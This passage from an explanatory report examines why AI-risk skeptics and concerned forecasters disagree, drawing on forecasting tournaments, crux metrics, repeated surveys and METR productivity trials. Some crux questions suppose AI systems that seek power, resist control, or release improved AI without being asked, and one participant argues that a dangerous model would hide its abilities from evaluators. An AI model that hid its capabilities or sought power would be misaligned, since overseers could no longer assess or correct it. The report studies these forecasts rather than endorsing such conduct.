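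Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) write in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that this would be puzzling if the participants had been weighing the evidence as Bayes' rule requires. They find it less puzzling if people were looking to confirm what they already believed, and did so more freely on distant questions because nobody would soon prove them wrong. In support, they report that strong believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run, and overestimated other people's forecasts of AI risk.

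That evidence is suggestive, but careful reasoners with different priors could produce the same pattern. Someone who thinks AI becomes dangerous only once it surpasses people should be alarmed about 2100 but not about 2024. People who spend their time with like-minded colleagues will probably overestimate how widely others share their views, however well they reason.

In comments on the institute's announcement, some participants blamed the format. They described written threads in which replies could take more than a week, and teams of about a dozen people, most with anonymous usernames. Another commenter noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts who stayed may have been unusually open to strange ideas. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, so the two groups differed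 in more than expertise.

The tournament also gives some support to temperament as an explanation. People who gave higher estimates for AI risk tended to give higher ones for biological and nuclear risks too, as we would expect if some forecasters are gloomier than others. A belief that civilization is fragile or a habit of giving large percentages for unlikely events would have the same effect. But general gloom doesn't explain why the two groups were so much further apart on AI than on nuclear war.

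The tournament's short-run questions don't show which group to believe either. The two groups were about equally accurate overall on the 38 that resolved by mid-2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

### Eight weeks with the other side

The institute designed its next project partly to answer these complaints. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 "skeptics" and 11 "concerned" participants in April and May 2023, and described the project in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). They later published the work in *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025).

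The skeptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and had written good rationales. The researchers expected the concerned participants to put that chance above 10%. This group was made up of AI safety researchers and generalists who knew AI well, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project.

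All participants forecast the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant either extinction or a collapse that, for at least a million years, keeps the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year. The skeptics read a series of essays on why this century may be decisive, and most of them attended question sessions with specialists in AI risk. All participants argued on an online forum. Every two weeks, each had a call with someone from the other side, in which they summarized each other's views and looked for cruxes. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

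| | Skeptics, start | Skeptics, end | Concerned, start | Concerned, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.1% | 0.12% | 25% | 20% |
| Mean | 0.54% | 0.46% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Lowest | 0.0000001% | 0.0001% | 4% | 2.4% |
| Highest | 3% | 2% | 65% | 55% |

At the start, the median concerned participant's odds were 333 times the median skeptic's. After eight weeks of discussion, they were about 208 times as high, a reduction by a factor of about 1.6. A single result with a likelihood ratio of ten, like those in the example of the skeptic and the agnostic, would change a person's odds by a factor of ten.

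Even this small convergence owed little to the arguments. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them, but three of the six cited how governments and the public reacted to AI that spring, just after the release of GPT-4. Only one cited a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans appeared, which sounds like a lesson from the debate. There was no comparison group that made the same forecasts without the discussion, so we can't tell how much of the change would have happened anyway.

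Some skeptics raised their forecasts and others lowered them. One doubled a forecast because most other people's were higher. Another saw about a 50% chance of changing their forecast within seven years, almost certainly upward, and noticed that this was inconsistent. A forecast should already equal the average of the forecasts a person expects to hold later, so someone who expects to raise it should raise it now. The skeptic multiplied the forecast by ten, which still left it far below one in a million.

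### Did they misunderstand each other?

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the disagreement. One was that the two sides had never properly engaged with each other's arguments, as some readers of the tournament's results had suspected. The researchers found moderate evidence against this.

At the end of the project, participants were asked for the three best arguments on each side. Skeptics said that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out by 2100, that killing everyone is hard, and that theoretical arguments deserve little weight without real examples. The concerned participants summarized the skeptics' position almost identically. The skeptics correctly named several of the concerned group's arguments, including that AI is progressing quickly, that base rates are hard to use for unprecedented events, and that aligning AI with human values is technically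 difficult.

A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's overview pointed out that the skeptics' summary left out an important argument by the concerned group, that *survival* requires many things to go right, some of them unlikely. This omission is more serious than missing a technical detail because the argument is the mirror image of the skeptics' leading one.

The test was also fairly lenient. The researchers themselves judged how well the lists matched and did not ask participants whether the other side had understood them. Some participants complained of being misunderstood. "Moderate" therefore seems to describe the evidence fairly, although the report's conclusion upgrades it to "strong". Still, it would be hard to argue after this project that the skeptics had never heard the case for concern.

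### Measuring the worth of a crux

The second explanation was that the two sides expected different things to happen by 2030. If so, they should agree more once they know what happened. The participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes and turned the best into forecasting questions. Participants spent about ten minutes on each of 33 questions and about an hour on each of four others. They forecast how likely each event was, and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if the event happened. The researchers calculated the likelihood of catastrophe if the event didn't happen.

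To rank the questions, they used two measures. The *value of information* is how much a person expects to learn about the risk from the answer. It starts from a standard measure of uncertainty about an event with probability *p*:

uncertainty = −*p* ln *p* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*)

Uncertainty is zero when *p* is 0 or 1 and highest when *p* is 0.5. The value of information is a person's current uncertainty minus the average uncertainty they will have once they know the answer. Dividing this difference by their current uncertainty gives a percentage. A question whose answer revealed whether the catastrophe will happen would score 100%.

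The *value of discrimination* is how much the answer should reduce the disagreement between two people. If their probabilities are *p* and *q*, their disagreement is

(*p* − *q*) × ln(odds of *p* / odds of *q*)

which adds up what each would gain in forecasting score by adopting the other's view, if the other is right. The value of discrimination is the disagreement now minus the average disagreement after the answer. It is negative if the answer is likely to push them further apart.

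The leading crux was whether METR or a similar group will conclude by the end of 2030 that the most advanced models have certain dangerous capabilities that would make them hard for people to control. The report illustrates this crux with two participants under aliases, the skeptic Blake and the concerned Yael.

| | Blake | Yael | Gap in percentage points | Disagreement by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
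| Chance that evaluators find the capabilities | 15% | 31.5% | | |
| Risk of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 | 1.135 |
| Risk if they find them | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 | 1.603 |
| Risk if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 | 0.923 |

Yael's uncertainty is 0.538 now. It would rise to 0.615 if evaluators find the capabilities and fall to 0.492 if they don't. The probability-weighted average is 0.315 × 0.615 + 0.685 × 0.492, or about 0.531, so the answer should remove only about 1.4% of the uncertainty.

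To average the disagreement, the researchers need one probability for the pair. They take the geometric mean of the two people's odds, which gives 22.2%. The expected disagreement is then

0.222 × 1.603 + 0.778 × 0.923 ≈ 1.074

which is about 5.4% less than 1.135. In percentage points, the same weighting reduces the gap from 22.7 to about 21.7. (Rosenberg and colleagues give a reduction of 1.2 points, apparently because they apply the percentage from the formula to the gap itself.)

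This modest narrowing depends on whose probability we use. Yael's own estimate of 31.5% gives an expected gap after the answer of 0.315 × 30.3 + 0.685 × 19.2, which is still 22.7 points. Yael can't expect to become less worried on average, because the forecast of 22.9% already accounts for both outcomes. Blake's estimate of 15% gives an expected gap of 20.9 points, since Blake thinks evaluators will probably find nothing and Yael will then become a little less worried. So the measure partly reflects one side's confidence that the other side will turn out to be wrong.

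### Which cruxes would narrow the gap

The table gives the percentage of disagreement that each question would remove for the median pair of one skeptic and one concerned participant. All the events are for 2030 except the last, which is for 2070.

| Event | Disagreement removed |
|---|---|
| Evaluators find dangerous capabilities (ten-minute forecasts) | 5.7% |
| Evaluators find dangerous capabilities (one-hour forecasts) | 5.4% |
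| A robot assembles a complicated model car from instructions | 2.8% |
| Major powers declare war on each other | 2.1% |
| Developers shut down an expensive AI system because it seeks power | 2.0% |
| An AI incident serves as a "warning shot" | 1.6% |
| AI writes and releases better AI-writing software without being asked | 1.6% |
| The computing needed for top performance falls 100-fold within a month | 1.4% |
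| A particular set of proposed AI policies takes effect | −7.1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | −10.3% |
| The world economy grows by more than 15% in a year | −5.3% |

No question about the years before 2030 came close to settling the dispute. Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that short-term expectations explain little of it. They did not ask what would happen if several surprising events occurred together, so we can't add up the percentages.

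Because the skeptics' forecasts start so low, they can't consistently expect any question to raise them much. Someone at 0.1% can give at most a 10% chance of later moving above 1%, since a 10% chance of reaching 1% already accounts for the whole 0.1%. The median skeptic would go from 0.1% to 1% if evaluators found the dangerous capabilities, but gave that finding only a 1% chance, compared with 25% for the median concerned participant.

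The median concerned participant gave the policies a 65% chance of taking effect and the median skeptic gave them 15%, so disagreement about the policies would probably grow. If the policies don't take effect, as the skeptics expect, the concerned group will become more worried because it had expected them to.

The question of whether alignment researchers will change their minds is similar, but it also shows whom each side trusts. It was the concerned group's most informative question for 2030, yet the answer would not change the median skeptic's forecast. The skeptics' most informative question was whether superforecasters will come to see a much larger risk, and this mattered less to the concerned group. Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that people expect a colleague whose reasoning they trust to change position only for a good reason than that each side defers blindly to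 its friends. Either way, the same announcement would have a different likelihood ratio for each group.

People within each group also disagreed about what events would mean. Five concerned participants would raise their estimates by 5 to 20 percentage points if evaluators found the dangerous capabilities. Another would lower theirs from 60% to 3%, reasoning that a dangerous system clever enough to have these abilities would hide them, so a system that revealed them would probably be safe. People disagreed even more about economic growth above 15%. Ten of the 22 said it would make a catastrophe more likely. Eight said it would make one less likely, reasoning that an economy can hardly grow that fast unless people have learned to control powerful AI. The remaining four saw no connection.

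Several popular topics were poor cruxes. The median member of each group would not change their view at all if the government required companies to test AI systems before release, or if US growth averaged at least 4% from 2023 to 2030. Some participants pointed out that the United States had grown about that fast in the late 1990s. These results make it less likely that economic news in the next few years will settle the dispute about danger.

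### Longer horizons and broader harms

The evidence better supported the third explanation, that the sides disagree about the longer run. Both expected AI to outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive fields by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% among skeptics and 88% among the concerned. But they disagreed about when AI will displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median answer was 2045 among the concerned and 2450 among skeptics, three of whom answered "never".

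The skeptics therefore can't be giving such a low risk by 2100 mainly because they expect highly capable AI to arrive late. In interviews and written comments, they said that a long tail of important tasks would still need people, that robotics would lag, and that companies or governments might not deploy powerful AI widely. The median skeptic gave a 20% chance that powerful AI will exist by 2100 without wide deployment, compared with 4% for the concerned group. Rosenberg and colleagues found that the groups also disagreed about whether AI will develop goals that lead to human extinction, how hard it is to kill everyone, and how well society will respond. These are all forecasts or causal claims, the same kinds of premise that dominated the podcast debates about extinction.

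At a participant's suggestion, the researchers also asked about a wider set of harms over the next thousand years. These included extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and very low well-being, defined as people in the median country rating their lives below 4 out of 10.

| When at least one of these harms happens | Concerned median | Skeptic median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
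| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not in the next 1,000 years | 60% | 70% |

(Medians of separate answers need not add up to 100%.) Over the whole period, the concerned group put the chance of serious harm at 40% and the skeptics at 30%. Rosenberg and colleagues regard this as substantial evidence that the groups disagree less over longer horizons and about broader harms.

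The agreement comes partly from grouping different harms together. For the years before 2100, the skeptics' medians for the separate outcomes add up to about 7.6%, including 6.5 points for very low well-being without mass death. The concerned group's medians add up to 23.5%, including only 3 points for low well-being and 15.5 for extinction. So when both groups say that AI may go badly this century, they mostly have different events in mind. The researchers did not ask for such a breakdown after 2100.

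Skeptics think mass death from AI is more likely than extinction, but the two groups are still far apart on it. The median concerned participant put the chance of AI killing more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100 at 32%, and the median skeptic put it at 1%.

Many skeptics nonetheless considered their own estimates worryingly high. One wrote that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying calls for the same policies as a 25% chance.

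### Two ideas of what is normal

The remaining explanation was that the groups have different general outlooks, which would influence their views on much more than AI. Rosenberg and colleagues found signs of this throughout the discussions. Skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly and that theories about the future rarely prove correct. The concerned group began with the fact that when a more intelligent species arrives, less intelligent ones often die out, as many large mammals did after humans reached their continents.

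A concerned participant described the difference especially clearly. Skeptics list the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out and multiply their probabilities. Concerned people list the things that must go right for humanity to survive and multiply those. Suppose there are five conditions in each list, each with a 70% chance given that the earlier ones hold. All five hold with a probability of

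0.7⁵ ≈ 17%

The skeptic concludes that extinction has a 17% chance, while the concerned person concludes that survival has a 17% chance and extinction has 83%. Both distrust long chains of events and use the same arithmetic. They differ in which outcome they treat as the default, which resembles the choice of a reference class in LEAP's rationales. Both lists are also incomplete, because humanity could die out or survive without meeting all five conditions.

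The report says that the concerned group put more weight on theoretical arguments with several steps. Readers of the institute's overview questioned whether this is a general outlook. One pointed out that these people might reason this way only about AI, so we would need to know how they reason about other subjects. Another suggested that anyone who predicts a break with the past has to use theory, because there are no past cases to cite. If so, the style of argument would result from the disagreement rather than cause it.

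A third reader accepted that explanation but did not think it excused the failure to persuade. The reader argued that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, so failing to persuade people with good forecasting records is a strong sign that the argument is weak. This is a reasonable point about how an outsider should weigh the evidence, but its strength depends on whether skill at forecasting political events over a year or two carries over to forecasting AI over most of a century. Rosenberg and colleagues stress that nobody knows whether it does.

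The researchers inferred the different outlooks from reading comments and did not test for them. They could have done so by asking the same people about other disputed predictions, such as the long-run effects of climate change or gene editing. If people relied on theoretical arguments or precedent to the same degree on those questions as on AI, that would suggest their outlooks are general. The researchers also noticed that skeptics spent more time on questions and met more deadlines, and suggested that skeptics may be more conscientious. But they did not measure personality, and they had chosen the skeptics partly for their careful work in the tournament.

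### What 22 people can show

The institute chose participants because they disagreed, so their estimates don't show how common either view is. The two groups also differed in profession. Nine of the 11 skeptics were superforecasters, while everyone in the concerned group was a domain expert, many with links to effective altruism. Any difference between the groups could come from forecasting experience, training, social circle or opinions about AI, and two skeptical domain experts are too few to separate these explanations. In LEAP, superforecasters and experts gave similar forecasts on most questions, which is another reason not to treat the gap as a general difference between them.

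It is hard to say whether so little change is unusual. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations whether they or their opponents had changed their beliefs. About 34% reported a change, 24% reported none and 41% gave complicated answers. But scholars in these collaborations usually run a new study together and can react to its results. The participants in the AI project had little except each other's arguments, and most had probably encountered many of those before.

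The wording of the cruxes also caused trouble. One skeptic noted that a model might have the dangerous capabilities in a form too weak to threaten anyone. Another thought that safety organizations had an incentive to announce that they had found such capabilities. A skeptic who imagines a technicality and a concerned person who imagines an emergency may appear to disagree about what an event means when they are thinking of different events. Better definitions would help, but *conditional forecasting as model parameterization* raises the deeper difficulty that people may divide the problem into different parts, not just assign different probabilities to the same ones.

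Some answers were also unstable. The researchers asked twice about two incidents in which AI kills large and increasing numbers of people. The median concerned participant put the risk of existential catastrophe if this happened at 37% after ten minutes' thought, but at 17% after an hour. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's notes to the data, participants also changed their overall risk estimates during the project, so one person may have different starting estimates for different cruxes. With measures this noisy and so few people, the ranking of most cruxes could easily change in a new sample.

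All the forecasts date from the spring of 2023, when GPT-4 was new. The median concerned participant gave a 10% chance, and the median skeptic 20%, that AI would pass the project's test for solving novel math problems by 2030. AI has become much better at mathematics since 2023, and participants who had seen today's models might choose quite different cruxes. But this progress would not have brought the two groups closer to agreement, because both had said that passing the test would hardly affect their estimates of the danger.

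### Looking for better questions

The cruxes may have been weak because nobody had found the right questions. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) searched more systematically in *Conditional Trees*, interviewing 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. Each interviewee named a plausible event that would substantially change their estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100. They could then name later events that would matter if the first one happened, so the answers formed a branching tree with questions for 2030, 2050 and 2070.

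The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions, and eight superforecasters judged how informative they were. The researchers then compared 13 of these with ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. Nine of the 13 scored higher than every platform question. For questions about 2030, the new ones were on average nine times as informative as the platform ones, a statistically significant difference. For later dates they were eleven times as informative, but that difference could have been due to chance.

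| Question | Share of maximum value of information |
|---|---|
| AI causes deaths on a large scale and the response is ineffective | 6.34% |
| AI systems deprive many people of money, movement or other freedoms | 3.55% |
| Revenue from deep learning | 1.68% |
| Developers try to disable an AI system that seeks power | 1.59% |
| Best question from the platforms: success in aligning superintelligence | 0.28% |

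The platforms were not designed to find cruxes, so they were an easy standard to beat. Even the best new question would remove only about 6% of the superforecasters' uncertainty, on average.

More informative questions also don't necessarily reduce disagreement. McCaslin and colleagues measured what would change the minds of skeptical superforecasters, not what would bring their views closer to those of experts. They found weak evidence that the two groups value different questions. Both cared about concrete harms, but experts were more interested in whether researchers succeed in aligning AI. Every participant was either a concerned expert or a fairly skeptical superforecaster, so profession and opinion were even harder to separate than in the 2023 project, which included two skeptical experts. Interviews with skeptical AI researchers and worried superforecasters would show whether profession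 or opinion determines what people count as evidence.

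## Repeated surveys and changes of mind: the effect of exposure to new models

The skeptics and concerned participants of 2023 argued for eight weeks, but the project gave them no new experience of AI. People may need such experience to change their minds. According to the exposure hypothesis, direct experience of capable AI changes forecasts more than reading about the same facts. People can get this experience by using current public models, seeing a company's unreleased models, or watching AI succeed at work they know well.

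If using models changes people's minds, skeptics who start using a frontier model every day should change their forecasts within weeks or months. If seeing unreleased models changes minds, employees of frontier laboratories should change theirs before outsiders do. If seeing AI succeed in one's own field changes minds, mathematicians' forecasts should have moved more in 2026 than historians'.

### LEAP asks the same question twice

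In the summer of 2025, LEAP first asked its panelists about AI's impact by 2040, and it repeated the question between April 20 and May 11, 2026. On its impact scale, credit cards are at level 7, electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. Each panelist divides 100% probability among the levels, which gives an expected level. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the answers of people who took part both times, including 264 experts and superforecasters.

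| Group | Expected level, summer 2025 | Expected level, spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The gap between experts and superforecasters fell by about half, from 0.36 levels to 0.17, which fits the idea that people closest to the technology change their minds first and others catch up. But the gap between experts and the public grew from 0.68 to 0.81, although anyone could use a chatbot during those nine months. Superforecasters changed their views most. Most of them probably have no special access to AI, but they follow the news closely and earn prizes for accuracy, so attention may explain their change better than experience does.

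Individual answers changed much more than the averages. About 74% of participants stayed within one level of their first answer, while 15% rose and 11% fell by more than a level. If the changes follow a bell curve, their standard deviation is about 0.9 levels, more than twice the superforecasters' average change. Some people whose answers fell may have found the year's progress disappointing. Others may just have answered a difficult question differently the second time. Asking it again after two weeks without major news would show how common that is.

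Group averages don't show whether experts moved closer to one another. The share of experts who considered level 8 the most likely outcome rose from 38% to 53%, so there was some clustering. Part of this could be regression to the mean, because someone whose first answer was unusually low by chance will probably give a higher one next time.

The institute could also run a small test on its existing data from the second survey. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR reported that Anthropic's Mythos model could complete software tasks of 3 hours and 6 minutes with 80% reliability, about twice the figure panelists had seen as background. Experts had expected only a little more than that by the end of the year. If panelists who answered in the last three days gave higher forecasts than similar panelists who answered earlier, the news probably caused the difference. That difference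 would measure the effect of reading about a model, a baseline that the effect of using one would have to exceed.

Panelists gave their second answers before AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, so a third round would be a more demanding test.

### Mathematicians in 2026

Few fields have had as much direct exposure to AI's success as mathematics. In February, the blog Computational Complexity (2026) quoted the mathematician Martin Hairer as saying that mathematics was "quite 'safe'", because he had seen no plausible example of a language model having a genuinely new idea. The blogger didn't disagree, though he added that a few months earlier he would have said AI had yet to prove a new theorem, and that this was no longer true. In May an AI model disproved a well-known geometry conjecture by Paul Erdős, and ten more advances followed in August.

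Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026), in *Early career researcher responses to AI in math*, surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs between September 17 and October 8, as the Navier–Stokes result became public. About 70% said they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics over the previous couple of months.

That change is large and recent, but it is a change in career plans, which can have several causes. A student may leave because they expect AI to prove theorems better than people soon, because they think universities will cut funding in anticipation, or because they don't enjoy working with AI. One respondent wrote that the main problem was not enjoying the "maximum AI" version of mathematics. The survey also relied on people's memories of how their plans had changed, with no earlier answers for comparison. It spread through departmental email lists and word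 of mouth, so worried people may have been more likely to reply, and the three researchers describe it as an informal temperature check.

The written comments are more useful for the exposure hypothesis because they come from both heavy users and people who avoid AI. One heavy user got more done and spent more time on the big picture, but suspected that AI would overtake people at that too within a year or two. This person found it paradoxical to be more productive yet "much more pessimistic about the future". Another respondent tested AI on a small lemma and called the attempt a waste of time and money. The model's answer was correct that the lemma was true, but the proof was faulty and the model couldn't produce the citations it had offered.

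Some people who expected AI to transform mathematics hardly used it. One non-user was influenced by other people's use of AI, having seen AI results overtake collaborators' papers, and was now afraid to commit to any published problem. A few respondents worried most that AI would kill everyone. One of them cited how many informed and thoughtful people believe it, a reason that has little to do with mathematics or with using AI.

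Etingof (2026), a mathematician at MIT, observed in May that colleagues' attitudes to AI ranged from boycotts and skepticism to jubilation and fear of becoming irrelevant. They had much the same tools but different circumstances. An established mathematician, writing in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics* (2026), calls AI "a fantastic tool" at this stage of a career, and has used it to prove new theorems and proofread exams. The same mathematician warns that the field must protect what matters before it is irreversibly destroyed. This mathematician and worried students seem to agree that AI will change mathematics enormously, but to differ in how much they personally stand to lose.

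AI's success in mathematics probably raised mathematicians' expectations, but the survey can't show by how much, or whether they now expect more from AI outside mathematics, which is what matters for transformative AI.

### Patel's change of mind

Dwarkesh Patel's change of mind is unusually well documented. In a 2025 interview he gave a 60% chance of AGI by 2040, according to the Limitless Podcast. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) writes that earlier in 2026 he would still have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. By November he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030 at the latest.

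One of his reasons is evidence from inside the AI labs. OpenAI reported that the 10% of its researchers who use AI most increased their use of coding agents from about $1,000 a day at the start of the summer to more than $7,000 a day by the end of August. Anthropic reported that its model Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February.

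Patel's other main reason is progress in mathematics. He recalls that models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, whereas in 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. He concedes the philosopher Toby Ord's point that there is little evidence of AI asking powerful questions or opening new fields, but argues that this matters less in AI research than in mathematics. Mathematicians value a solved conjecture largely for the understanding it brings, whereas an AI company is satisfied if a new recipe makes training cheaper, even if nobody knows why it works. An AI that persistently combines known ideas and tests the results could therefore be more useful in AI research than in mathematics.

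None of these reasons comes from Patel's own use of AI. He used the models every day before and after he changed his mind, and he says he had spent a year and a half arguing that their inability to learn on the job limits their usefulness. He still thinks it is wrong to expect GPT-6 to automate all white-collar work. He changed his forecast because of other people's results, an argument about what those results imply, and three months of debating the question. His case supports the view that evidence changes minds, but not the view that the evidence has to be first-hand.

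Reading METR's assessment of AI research at Anthropic also changed the researcher Tom Davidson's mind. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson 2026) describes a strong shift toward expecting full automation of AI research soon, because AI was already better at research than he had realized and was improving faster. He shifted only moderately toward expecting an intelligence explosion afterward. Progress had roughly doubled in speed without a shortage of chips for experiments, which he thinks refutes the strongest claims about such bottlenecks, but a bottleneck could still appear later. The same evidence can therefore bring two people closer on when AI research will be automated, even if they still disagree widely about what will happen afterward.

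### People inside the laboratories

The METR assessment also shows that much remains open to interpretation even after someone has seen inside a company. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analyzed, and falls to 1.4 if the analysis includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. It added that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were significantly uncertain about it.

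If early access to new models were the main cause of disagreement, insiders should expect transformative AI sooner than outsiders do. LEAP offers little support for this, since its respondents from industry make forecasts similar to those of its other experts, but few of the industry respondents work at the leading companies.

Early access to models doesn't guarantee accurate expectations. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, told Patel in September that "we never want to be in a situation again where we underestimate the AI". The word "again" suggests that people with access to OpenAI's unreleased models had underestimated them.

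Little evidence relates how much people use AI to their forecasts, but a survey from spring 2026 comes close. METR (2026) asked people how much AI tools had changed the value of their work. The median respondent thought AI had multiplied it by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and expected 2.5 in March 2027. METR's own staff gave lower estimates of value than any other group surveyed. They know the models well, but they also know about an experiment in which developers badly misjudged how much AI was helping them.

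### How use can mislead

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 experienced programmers for *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. The programmers listed 246 real tasks from software projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and the researchers randomly decided for each task whether the programmer could use AI. Before the study, the programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24% on average. Afterward, they believed it had saved them 20%, but tasks had taken 19% longer when they could use AI.

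For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, the programmers in the study predicted 76 minutes with it, later believed it had taken 80, and actually needed 119. Their experience corrected 4 minutes of a 43-minute error. Programmers normally do each task only once, so they can't compare their time with how long it would have taken without AI. Those in the study accepted less than 44% of the code that AI suggested, and spent time writing prompts and checking results. Becker and colleagues found no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours with the main tool.

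AI did not slow the programmers down on the tasks where they expected it to help most, so they had learned from experience which tasks suited it. But they could not tell whether it helped overall.

Experts' forecasts were worse, and specialist knowledge of AI made practically no difference to them. In advance, 34 economists predicted that AI would cut the time by 39%, and 54 machine learning experts, some of them from frontier laboratories, predicted 38%.

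This small study tested early 2025 models on large projects the programmers already knew well, where help is least useful. METR (2026) began repeating the experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones.

| Programmers | Change in time when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original study, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Ten returning programmers, later study | −18% | −38% to +9% |
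| New programmers, later study | −4% | −15% to +9% |

AI probably sped programmers up by then, though neither of the later results rules out zero effect. One of the original participants wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that a slowdown was plausible with the models of a few months earlier, but much harder to believe with the newer ones. That may well be right, but the programmers in the first study had also felt faster, even though it found that AI slowed them down.

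People who correctly judge how much AI speeds up their own work can still misjudge its wider effects. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. The tools made coding more productive, but firms' output of software rose by less. With AI agents, code took longer to review and more of it needed revision. A programmer in such a firm could accurately report a large gain and a reviewer a growing workload, and each might extrapolate from that experience to the whole economy.

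These errors were about what AI could do at the time, and are weak evidence of how fast it improves. A programmer who overrated the AI of early 2025 could still have been right to expect far better AI a year later. But the trials undermine the claim that heavy users must know better than everyone else.

### Who chooses to be exposed

Self-selection affects any comparison between AI users and non-users, including METR's later study. More programmers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, although the lower pay ($50 an hour instead of $150) probably contributed. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20.

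Suppose a programmer has 30 equally long tasks, and AI would save 80% of the time on ten of them and nothing on the rest. The average saving is

(10 × 80%) / 30 ≈ 27%

If the programmer withholds five of the ten tasks that suit AI, the study measures

(5 × 80%) / 25 = 16%

METR therefore considers its later estimates likely to be too low.

Selection would have the opposite effect on a survey of forecasts, because people who expect a lot from AI are more likely to use it. Of the mathematicians who described how they pay for an AI subscription, 62% paid for it themselves, which few people would do unless they expected it to be useful. Employees of AI companies have usually made a bigger commitment to the technology.

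A simple model shows how large the resulting correlation could be. Suppose that people's opinions of AI in 2022 correlate at 0.5 with how much they use it now and at 0.7 with their present forecasts, and that using AI has no effect on forecasts at all. Use and forecasts will still correlate at

0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35

A researcher who didn't know the earlier opinions could easily mistake this for an effect of exposure.

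Selection can also hide a real effect of AI use on forecasts. Some mathematicians avoid AI for ethical reasons, and one doctoral student avoided it out of concern that relying on it now would make it harder to solve problems later. If such people expect AI to become very powerful, a survey will include non-users who forecast transformative AI early, and using AI will appear to affect forecasts less than it does.

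### Assigning exposure at random

METR has tested a method that removes this kind of selection. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which all participants tried to make the same AI training program run faster. METR randomly gave them either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and each had eight hours of active working time. People using Fable 5 needed only about 4.4 hours to reach the results that Opus 4.6 users reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because assignment was random, enthusiasm for AI can't systematically explain the difference.

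The same design could test whether a month with a frontier model changes experts' forecasts. Researchers would offer a random half of the experts the best available model for free and the other half an older one, with training and time to use it on their own work. They would ask for forecasts before the month, at the end of it and a year later.

Researchers couldn't stop people in the second group from buying the better model, but they could allow for it. Suppose the offer raises the share of people who use the best model heavily from 30% to 70%, and the group that received the offer ends up giving transformative AI by 2040 a probability 4 percentage points higher. If the offer affects forecasts only by increasing heavy use, the effect on the people it persuaded to become heavy users is

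4 / (0.7 − 0.3) = 10 percentage points

If heavy use shifts forecasts by half a standard deviation, the two groups in such a study would differ by only 0.2 standard deviations, and the researchers would need about 400 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Using the earlier forecasts to remove stable differences between people would cut the number to about 200 per group, if the earlier and later forecasts correlate at 0.7.

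A company could test the effect of unreleased models by giving a random half of an expert panel access two months before release. If access itself changes experts' views, the two halves should diverge during those months and converge once everyone can use the model. The company would have to let the experts use the model freely, since experts who saw only chosen demonstrations would be reacting to the company's selection.

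Regular surveys in several fields would be a reasonable substitute for an experiment, since no one can assign breakthroughs to fields at random. Suppose mathematicians and historians both give a 30% chance of transformative AI by 2040 in one survey. AI then solves a famous mathematical problem, and the next survey finds 45% among mathematicians and 40% among historians. The historians' 10-point rise would be an estimate of the effect of the news alone, and the mathematicians' extra 5 points would be an estimate of the effect of the breakthrough being in their own field. Brandenberger and colleagues had received almost all the answers to their survey of young mathematicians when OpenAI released its results on hundreds of open problems on October 6, two days before the survey closed. They could send the same questions to the same departments again and add one asking for a forecast.

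## Scored forecasts: which disagreements evidence can settle

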